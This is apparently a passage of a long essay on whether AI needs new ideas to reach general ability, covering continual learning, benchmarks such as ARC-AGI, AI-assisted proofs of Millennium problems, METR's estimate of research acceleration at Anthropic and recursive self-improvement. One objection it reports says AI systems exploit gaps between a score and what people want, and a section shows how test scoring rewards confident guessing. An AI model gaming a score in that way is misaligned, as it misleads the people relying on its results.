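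Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that reinforcement learning could resemble the way people learn on the job. People notice when something goes well or badly and adjust. A model could do the same, but it is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt. Greenblatt regarded these as differences of degree and said models were already improving on both. He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most jobs. On programming tasks that took people three hours, he said, models failed mostly because they were confused or acted badly, and they would have failed on the first day of a job as well as the hundredth.

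Updating the parameters after deployment brings a further difficulty, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters serve many skills, so a change that improves a new skill can damage an old one. One remedy, which DeepMind published in 2017, adds a penalty for changing parameters that matter to earlier tasks:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

- θᵢ is the new value of parameter i, and θᵢ* is its value before the new training.
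- Fᵢ estimates how much the earlier tasks depend on that parameter.
- λ sets how strongly to protect the old skills.

If λ is too small, the network forgets, and if λ is too large, the network can hardly learn anything new. Another remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, but that requires storing them.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel used the missing ability to argue about when AGI would arrive. AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't. At a dinner he described, a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train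 for. Patel thought the reply missed what makes employees valuable, which is that nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their job, such as reading slides that each laboratory prepares differently.

The macrophage is a good example, but the argument about dates is weaker. A company that expects models to learn on the job in three years can still earn money from Excel skills until then. It may also be cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it separately. Patel accepted this for browsers and other common tools, but replied that most jobs also depend on company-specific knowledge. That's true, but it also makes spending on common skills weak evidence of when the companies expect to solve the rest.

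He predicted that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. (In November 2026, after the advances in mathematics, he brought forward his forecasts for AI considerably.)

Narrow systems already do some of this. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature that MVTec has added to its industrial inspection software so it can adapt when a production line changes. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested such methods on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without forgetting the older ones, although the factory could not keep all its past sensor data. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with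 the alternatives. But a maintenance model has one task and soon gets feedback on whether a machine failed, whereas Patel's editor has to learn from a remark like "this clip is boring".

Developers have mostly worked around the problem by saving information as text for the model to read later. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations, and programming tools keep files of notes about each project. Some companies also retrain their models on what customers do. The programming company Cursor reported in September 2025 that it was updating its code-suggestion model several times a day, based on which suggestions people accepted. That model learns from hundreds of millions of requests a day in deployment, but it learns what suits programmers in general.

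The companies don't seem to think this is enough. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a record of a May investor meeting, attributed to DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, in which continual learning is central to the company's research. DeepSeek has not confirmed the record. For general-purpose models, developers have worked around the problem of continual learning. The workaround is good enough for many programming projects but poor for skills that nobody can put into words.

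### Generalisation and data efficiency

ARC-AGI, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, is meant to measure generalisation directly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. Because every puzzle has its own rule, memorising old answers should not help much.

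OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% of a set of unpublished puzzles in 2024. At the end of that year, its reasoning model o3 solved 76%, or 88% with far more computation. Chollet's organisation released a harder version in March 2025, and the leading models solved only a few per cent of it. By December, a version of GPT-5.2 solved just over half.

Roitblat objects that developers could pass the test with a model that does no abstract reasoning. They could generate a huge number of possible grids, pay people to label the rules, and train a model to recognise them. Developers did train models on practice puzzles, so the scores probably overstate how well the models handle something new. But this doesn't explain why the same models also improved at programming and mathematics. The gap in generalisation seems to be shrinking steadily. Models do poorly on each harder test at first, but they then close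 the gap faster than they did on the previous one.

Data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, has changed less. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about a trillion words. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, ten thousand times fewer. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank of players in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, began by imitating 971,000 human games, more than eighteen years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. It then practised against copies of itself for far longer.

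Once trained, a language model needs much less data to learn something new. GPT-3 could already pick up a simple new task from a few examples in its instructions. A company also pays for the training data only once, then runs millions of copies of the model. Greenblatt expected AI to reach a very high level in these ways long before it could learn from as little experience as a person does.

He also put the computation a human brain does in a lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations. Training runs already use hundreds of times as much. He pointed out that if a new method learned as efficiently as the brain, in both data and computation, existing data centres could train systems far more capable than any person. Developers have worked around poor data efficiency wherever data is plentiful, but it remains a serious handicap for work with the biologist's slides and for robots.

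### Reliability and false statements

A reliable system gives the right result nearly every time, and people can tell when it hasn't. Sutskever said in 2023 that if language models disappointed economically, the most likely reason would be that users still had to check everything. If a model summarises 10,000 financial documents and makes a serious mistake in 1% of them, somebody has to check all 10,000 because nobody knows which hundred are wrong.

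The AAAI report calls factual accuracy and trustworthiness "the single largest topic of AI research today" but adds that most scientists don't expect a solution soon.

A good part of the problem comes from the way developers score their models. In September 2025 researchers at OpenAI argued that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses will therefore always score at least as well as one that admits ignorance. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, a model that is right with probability p gains by answering only when

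p > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should always guess. With a penalty of three points, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. OpenAI illustrated the difference with two of its models on obscure factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined to answer about half of the questions, getting 22% right and 26% wrong. Its accuracy was no better, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers.

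Penalizing wrong answers hardly requires a new approach to AI, but it works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. A model that is confidently wrong in 26% of cases is still far from reliable. False statements are becoming less common, especially when models can search for sources, but nobody has shown how to make them rare enough that people could stop checking.

### Video and the physical world

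Text suits prediction well because a model can give a probability to every possible next token. Video is much harder to predict. Even for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of grey, the number of possible versions has more than 24,000 digits. Most of the differences between these versions, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, don't matter for a task like crossing the road.

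LeCun proposes a design that predicts less detail: one network turns each stretch of video into a short numerical description, and a second network predicts the description of the next stretch. The descriptions can omit details that are hard to predict, such as the movement of leaves. In June 2025 Meta published a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could plan movements for arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data, and it picked up and moved unfamiliar objects with success rates of 65% to 80%. That's impressive for so little robot data, but a failure rate of at least 20% would be too high for many jobs.

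Patel argues that robot bodies are not the main obstacle, because people can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little practice and get useful work out of them. On this view, the hardware is good enough for many jobs but lacks a controller that learns as a person does. Without one, companies collect recordings from a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry.

Some researchers go further and think that intelligence requires a body. The AAAI report states that an agent can get the common sense it needs for the real world only by interacting with it. That claim was too strong for common sense in general, since language models picked up a great deal of it from text, but it is more plausible for skills such as feeling when a jar lid is about to loosen. Waymo's taxis show that a machine can learn to act safely in the physical world when a company spends many years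 on one activity. This gap is shrinking too, but one kind of activity at a time, and general-purpose robots are much further behind than programs that write software.

### Long tasks with many steps

Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which may include stepping over the cat. People move between these levels without effort. Sceptics doubted that a system trained to predict the next word could do so, and LeCun gave a simple reason in 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

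(1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of error per token, e, is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance.

Reasoning models now write tens of thousands of tokens before answering and do better because of it. The formula is correct if models can't recover from mistakes, but these models often notice a mistake and go back. They learned this mainly through reinforcement learning.

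To measure progress on long tasks, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that the pace may have increased. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a wide margin of error. Reaching tasks that take a 40-hour working week would require about three more doublings, or 21 months at the seven-month pace. By December 2026, the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

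A 50% success rate is a low standard, though. For an 80% success rate, METR's estimate for the same model was only 27 minutes. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, the figure would have been about an hour and a half. So the model failed on quite a few short tasks even though it managed some very long ones, which is the unevenness that puzzled Sutskever. METR's tasks also have clear goals and results that a computer can check, whereas Patel's test was a week of doing a small company's taxes, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gave even odds that AI would manage it by 2028. Of the problems on these lists, long tasks have shown the fastest measured progress, which came largely from extending existing methods.

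### Unsolved, fundamental and routine

People can call a problem fundamental just because it is unsolved. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because no text explains it. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would fail, but GPT-4 answered such questions correctly fourteen months later.

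Winograd schemas are a more careful example, because their designers published them as a test in 2011. One includes the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", and the program has to work out who "they" are. Changing "feared" to "advocated" changes the answer from the councilmen to the demonstrators. The designers thought that a program would need common sense to pass and that statistics about words would not be enough. By 2019 neural networks trained on text were answering about 90% of the schemas correctly. Roitblat suggests that the networks may have relied on associations, such as a link between demonstrators and advocating. That was a fair suspicion about those networks, but it is hard to maintain now that their successors can follow long and unfamiliar stories.

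In the AAAI survey, 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning similarly thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at the human level. Leading models now reason very well in ordinary language, and a neural network does most of this reasoning. Marcus can answer that the models also run programs and use proof checkers, which are symbolic tools. He has a point, but the networks learned to use these tools and often write the programs themselves.

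The opposite mistake is to call a problem routine because laboratories are working on it. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that language models' false statements would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Every leading company worked on the problem, and false statements became less common, but nobody eliminated them. Earlier predictions about driverless cars had failed in a similar way.

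Adversarial examples are a clearer case. In 2013 researchers found that they could make a neural network misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Thousands of papers followed. On a standard test with small pictures of ten kinds of object, ordinary networks get nearly all the unaltered pictures right, but even the best networks of 2024 got about a quarter wrong under attack. The problem met every condition in the effort argument, including quick and cheap tests, and progress was still very slow.

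In each of these cases, the rate of measured progress would have been a better guide than the label "needs new ideas". Scores on Winograd schemas were rising quickly while many people still called common sense out of reach, and scores against adversarial attacks rose slowly for a decade. Continual learning has no agreed measure for general-purpose models, so neither side can cite a rate of progress.

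Patel wrote in December 2025 that he expected to discover further obstacles by 2030. AI had already overcome the ones he once thought were the last, including general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning. If somebody had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that the work involved more than he had realised. People often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, but he thought that doing so was partly justified. I agree that he should have changed his mind about what the work requires. But he should also have noticed how quickly AI overcame the earlier obstacles, and nothing could refute a sceptic who only ever adds new ones.

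### How long would a new idea take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that even if the sceptics are right that AGI needs something as new as the transformer, this is no reason to expect a long wait. He asks how far back in AI's history one must go to find the most recent idea that today's models and AGI will share. LeCun would keep deep learning and replace the language model, while Marcus would add something else to deep learning. By Alexander's dates, the transformer was nine years old in 2026 and modern deep learning was sixteen.

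He then applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that if something has lasted n years, it will probably last about n more. This is Cotton-Barratt's scale-free formula again, counting from the last big idea. It gives a 50% chance of another idea as important as the transformer within nine years, and a 25% chance within three. For one as important as deep learning, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to be enough also think AGI will take about three to five years.

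This is a good answer to anyone who takes "it needs a new paradigm" to mean "not in my lifetime". But the numbers depend heavily on the starting date. Alexander counts from the last breakthrough, whichever problem it solved. Researchers have been looking for a machine that learns as people do since about 1956, and if we count those 70 years instead, the chance doesn't reach 25% for another 23 years. Alexander could reply that most of the research has happened recently, and counting effort instead of years would shorten the wait a great deal. His estimate also assumes that AGI needs only one more big idea and that the next one will be it.

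Alexander also argues, without relying on Lindy's law, that companies have little reason to risk money on a new approach while the old one keeps improving. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. If the old approach stopped improving, he expects that they would spend a few months trying out ideas they already have, and that progress would then continue at about the same rate. Something like this happened with reasoning training in 2024, but that relied on reinforcement learning, which had existed for decades. Nobody yet knows whether there is already a method for learning a job as a person does.

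## Can AI systems supply the missing ideas themselves?

Alexander's argument leaves open who will find the next big idea. In the newest version of the effort argument, AI systems will. In the older version, the effort came from human researchers, so it could grow only as fast as companies could hire. If AI systems do the research, effort grows with compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. In five years, a fixed budget would pay for about a thousand times as many copies of today's systems, while a company that doubled its staff every year would have only 32 times as many people.

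A thousand times as many workers could still be too few, since nobody knows how much research a missing idea requires. But this version of the argument includes a reason why research effort would grow faster as AI improves, which the older version lacked.

### The feedback loop

The argument describes a loop:

1. An AI company uses its present systems for part of its research.
2. The research yields better methods, which the company uses to train systems that are more capable or cheaper to run.
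3. The company puts the new systems to work on research.
4. They get more done each month than the old ones did, so the next improvement comes sooner.

The last step can fail, because researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. Suppose that after each doubling of software efficiency, the AI workforce does *a* times as much research per month, but the next doubling requires *b* times as much research. Then

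time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × b / a

If each doubling of AI capability multiplies research output by *a* and the difficulty of the next doubling by *b*, progress speeds up only when *a* is larger than *b*. If the first doubling takes 12 months, *a* is 2 and *b* is 1.5, the next doublings take 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and even an endless series of them would fit into four years. If *a* and *b* are equal, every doubling takes a year. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 2.5, the next doublings take 15 months and then almost 19, so progress slows down even though the AI systems keep getting better.

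Genewein and colleagues call the first pattern hyperbolic growth, meaning that the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. They expect that in any finite system, frictions would bend the curve into an S shape long before it reached infinity, but nobody knows when those frictions would start to slow AI research. For computer chips, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply that *b* was only about 1.15 for each two-year doubling. That may be a poor guide to AI software, which involves a different kind of idea.

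The loop also requires AI systems that can find ideas people have missed. Mathematics offers the clearest evidence, because mathematicians had written down the problems long before AI systems tried them, and a computer can check the answers.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody can predict. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. If true, it would tightly limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

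On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was a set of files, about 17 million lines in total, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

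Alpöge made a large contribution. The problem had interested him since he was a student. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he had Claude start with an easier version of the mathematics, then steered the work towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So an expert chose the direction, and the AI supplied at least one idea the proof needed. The case doesn't show what Claude could have done without him. In an interview with Patel, the mathematician Terence Tao expected combinations of people and AI to dominate mathematics for a long time, and this proof fits that description.

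Nobody could read 17 million lines, so mathematicians checked the proof by machine. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records one such check, which Michael Rubinstein ran on servers at the University of Waterloo:

1. He compared the theorems, as stated in Lean, with what the hypothesis says, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would be worthless.
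2. He searched the files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
3. He compiled all 175,187 files and ran them through Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether each inference is valid.
4. He repeated the check with a second kernel that other programmers had written independently, which covered almost 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results.

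All the checks passed by the next day. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library also declared full confidence in the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six different kernels accepted it.

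The hypothesis is proved, but mathematicians are still working out why the proof works. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from a central inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further statements. It proves none of these outright and relies on the Lean files instead.

### Ten thousand agents

Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI had solved another of the seven Millennium Prize problems with much less human guidance, by its own account. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) found the proof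 in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly 440 years of full-time work for one person.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge said that OpenAI might have drawn on their work without crediting them. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) explains that they had developed related ideas partly with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI denied any connection (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners signed an open letter criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of the need to check results, give credit and pass on understanding.

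The dispute affects how much of the work can be credited to the agents' 88 hours, but not whether the proof is correct. If the agents started from only the published literature, they did in four days what mathematicians had failed to do in decades. But if they started from somebody else's promising method, they did only the last part of the work, and the hardest idea may have come from people. Outsiders can't settle this without OpenAI's records.

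### Can money buy an insight?

Past experience gave no reason to expect two such solutions in 2026. AI Impacts found that open conjectures have a half-life of 117 years, which implies a chance of about 0.6% that any particular one would be settled that year. With six Millennium Prize problems still open, the chance of at least two solutions in the same year was about 1 in 2,000, if the solutions were independent. Something had clearly changed, and AI is the obvious explanation.

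A proof checker lets an AI system try many bad ideas without a person having to judge each one. Suppose the system has a one-in-a-million chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. A million attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one proof, and the checker rejects the failures automatically. A mathematician who spent an hour judging each attempt would need 500 years of full-time work. With a checker, a company can therefore find a rare idea by paying for enough attempts.

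Having AI systems make many attempts at a problem is close to turning insight into grind, except that with grind people can be confident beforehand that the work will be enough. Before a company succeeds, it doesn't know whether the chance per attempt is one in a million or one in a trillion. People also hear far more about the problems AI solved than about those it tried and failed to solve. A better test would be to fix a list of open problems and a budget in advance, then count the solutions. Armstrong and Sotala's claim also still holds in one respect, since hardly anyone predicted the year AI would solve these problems, and an unpredictable solution can come early.

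In an essay quoted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord sees "very little evidence" that AI systems "can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and he's right that solving famous problems didn't require it. But Riemann had given a precise statement of his problem 167 years earlier, whereas nobody has defined, in a form a computer could check, what it would mean for a machine to learn a job as a person does.

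### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and results and notes that METR took no payment.

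The public estimate relies on an index that combines many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR settled on an estimate of roughly 2 but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

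Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop) that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. That reading no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

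METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic without that help would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of twice. The 80% guess is harder to assess than the estimate of speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that three of four measures of ability showed strong evidence of acceleration, and attributed it to reasoning models, which human researchers developed. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

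Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. As a result, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about the share due to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed that analysis too. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complicated work. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

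METR's headline figure matters less here than its finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". So far, the acceleration seems to come from AI systems doing a great deal of work for people who still provide most of the direction. That would speed up the search for a new idea, but it doesn't show that AI can find one alone.

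### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling the overall rate of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of research. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) illustrates this with the physicists at Los Alamos. If they had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time, because they also had to wait for other things.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the size of the effect. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes like this:

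1. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. If each used to supply half of it and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods supplied two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so methods that improve two to three times as fast require four to nine times as much labour.
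3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs still more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the total is now about ten times.

Anthropic employees informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, close to the estimate. But people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, and step 2 was assumed for convenience rather than measured. Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, infers that programming agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Colleagues at METR disagree with this conclusion.

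### Patel's change of mind

Patel had been one of the best-known sceptics about the short-term usefulness of language models. In November 2026 he said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He still did not think that models could do most jobs, but he now thought they could soon do AI research, which would then lead to models that could do all the others.

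Much of Patel's case rests on how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Two years later they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year after that, one solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel also cites the companies' own figures. Anthropic said that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their spending on programming agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 a day over one summer. Because the OpenAI figure measures spending, it is better evidence of demand for the agents than of what they achieve.

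His most original argument is that AI research suits present systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept, such as a group, can matter more to them than the answers to a hundred separate questions. AI companies want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and they don't need to know why a method works. A system that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas would therefore be of limited use to mathematicians but extremely valuable to an AI company.

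Patel's example is the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers already knew about attention and its advantages. His claim fits the history fairly well, but it benefits from hindsight. Somebody in 2015 would have had to pick that combination of ideas from a very large number of others. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of the transformer's advantage appeared only at large scale, so an AI system that tested every combination on small networks might have ranked it as one good idea among several.

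### Goals that are hard to check

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers several objections from readers. One reader, who used AI every day at work and saw nothing like what Patel described, asked whether Patel had a real job in which he did the same. Patel agreed with much of this, saying that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem but could not be his video editor. But he claimed that narrow systems that are very good at AI research could compress as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year, and that the systems at the end of that year would be generally capable.

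Cindy Wu's objection is more fundamental. Researchers have to define a score before they can automate improving it, and systems will exploit any difference between the score and what people want. She thinks turning vague concepts into precise goals is most of the work of making AGI. If so, an AI system that is very good at raising scores would still leave most of that work undone.

Patel replied that good measures of general ability already exist. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. They could also train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see how long it takes to work out general relativity. He added that good learning methods tend to be general. The transformer, designed to improve translation, turned out to work for images as well.

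The video game test is a good answer because it directly measures the ability to learn quickly, which models lack. Predicting unseen text is a weaker answer. Ivanov's study found that about half of the recent progress in reasoning models came at a fixed level of pretraining loss, so a system that worked only on reducing loss would miss a lot. The test with old texts would be convincing but expensive, since each attempt would mean training a new model from scratch.

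Wu had also doubted that AI could simply produce the necessary data. Patel described a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared training texts and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially, which didn't require expertise in other subjects. This is useful evidence that AI could automate the work, but the study covers only pretraining, and companies have needed specialists to build many of the practice tasks for later stages.

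John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described the difficulty as one of judgement when Patel (2026) interviewed him for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He said that models can't check their own work well enough, and that their weakest skills keep holding up progress. A researcher doesn't become a hundred times more productive just because a model can write vastly more code than a person. If AI makes 90% of a researcher's work a hundred times faster but leaves the other 10% unchanged, the whole job goes only about nine times faster.

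A conceptual breakthrough can also take a century to verify, as the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed with Patel. Riemann described curved spaces with any number of dimensions in 1854, and Einstein used that geometry to explain gravity in 1915. An automatic score in 1854 could not have rewarded the idea for that later use. AI research is easier in this respect, because a better training method usually shows its value within months. But an idea that performs badly until somebody improves it could still lose out, as neural networks did for decades.

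### Erdil's case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop will run very far on software alone. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he considers a case where compute and real-world data stay roughly fixed and better AI systems use them more efficiently. This might produce something like ten years of progress in six months, but only if the loop kept going through many tenfold improvements. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and doesn't think the evidence justifies a higher estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who argued the other side, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

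By Cotra's method, that scenario would take far more research labour. Ten years of progress in six months is twenty times the normal speed. If compute and methods have contributed equally so far, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve 39 times as fast. By her square rule, that takes about 1,500 times as much research labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

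Companies might be able to supply that much AI labour because the cost of running a copy falls so quickly. But the rule assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If a discovery requires a certain number of large training runs, more thinking stops helping once researchers have planned those runs well. To find out whether a new network design keeps its advantage at a thousand times the scale, they would probably have to train it at close to that scale. AI researchers could waste less computing power by choosing experiments better and stopping bad ones early, though nobody knows how much less.

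Kokotajlo expected the weaknesses of current systems, such as their need for huge amounts of data, to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI had automated research. This is the effort argument with AI systems as the researchers. It's stronger than the original because the workforce could be enormous and research at Anthropic has measurably accelerated. It still assumes that AI systems can find the necessary ideas and that the available computers are sufficient to test them.

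METR's estimate can't settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil, because a single doubling of speed is compatible with both a loop that continues and one that soon levels off. The next measurements will be more informative. If Kokotajlo is right, Anthropic's rate of progress should keep rising well beyond twice its old level, even without faster growth in compute. If the rate stays near twice its old level, or falls back as the easy ideas run out, Erdil's view will look much more plausible.

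### Skills that need contact with the world

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described another way the loop could disappoint. AI might become extremely good at everything people can turn into a test or a practice environment, yet remain much less useful elsewhere. Robots that work perfectly in simulation often fail in real rooms, a similar problem that roboticists call the "sim-to-real gap". Millidge thought this outcome unlikely for AI, since reinforcement learning already produces some skills that carry over to new situations. But he considered it the most likely technical reason the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036, especially if continual learning also proved very hard.

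Faster research helps less when experiments have to run in real time. A computer can check a proof within hours, but a company that wants to know whether an AI video editor is still improving after six months on the job has to wait six months. Running a thousand such trials at once would give it more data but not an earlier answer. Drug trials and tests of whether a robot's gripper wears out have the same problem.

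Patel suggests avoiding this problem by doing the slow part last. AI systems would first develop a much better general learner, using games and other quick tests, and that learner would then pick up jobs as people do. This could work, because people who learn new games quickly often learn other things quickly too. But several times already, models have done brilliantly on tests that only very capable people could pass and then failed at ordinary work. A system that mastered any new video game in an hour would be strong evidence that somebody had found the missing idea, but a company would still have to give it a job to confirm that it could learn one.

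## How have these expectations set the dates in long-range forecasts?

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Gaps of this size are normal in AI forecasting. Armstrong and Sotala analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each forecast to a single year, using the midpoint of any range, and found that forecasts fifty years apart were common.

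According to an old joke, AI is always twenty years away, and the database partly supports this. Of the 62 dates from experts, 21 (34%) were between 16 and 25 years after the forecast, as were 13 of the 33 dates (39%) from journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed were distributed in much the same way. There was less support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

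Armstrong and Sotala weren't surprised that the experts had no visible advantage. People become good at judgements they make often and can soon check, but nobody who predicts AGI gets that kind of feedback. They recommended breaking the problem into parts and building models that use data, which some forecasters had done but many had not.

Some twenty-year forecasts may be right despite this pattern. Someone who predicted twenty years in 1970 was badly mistaken, but the same prediction in 2010 gave a date of 2030, which now looks quite reasonable. However, someone who repeats the prediction every decade will eventually be right without having learned anything about AI.

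### Biological Anchors

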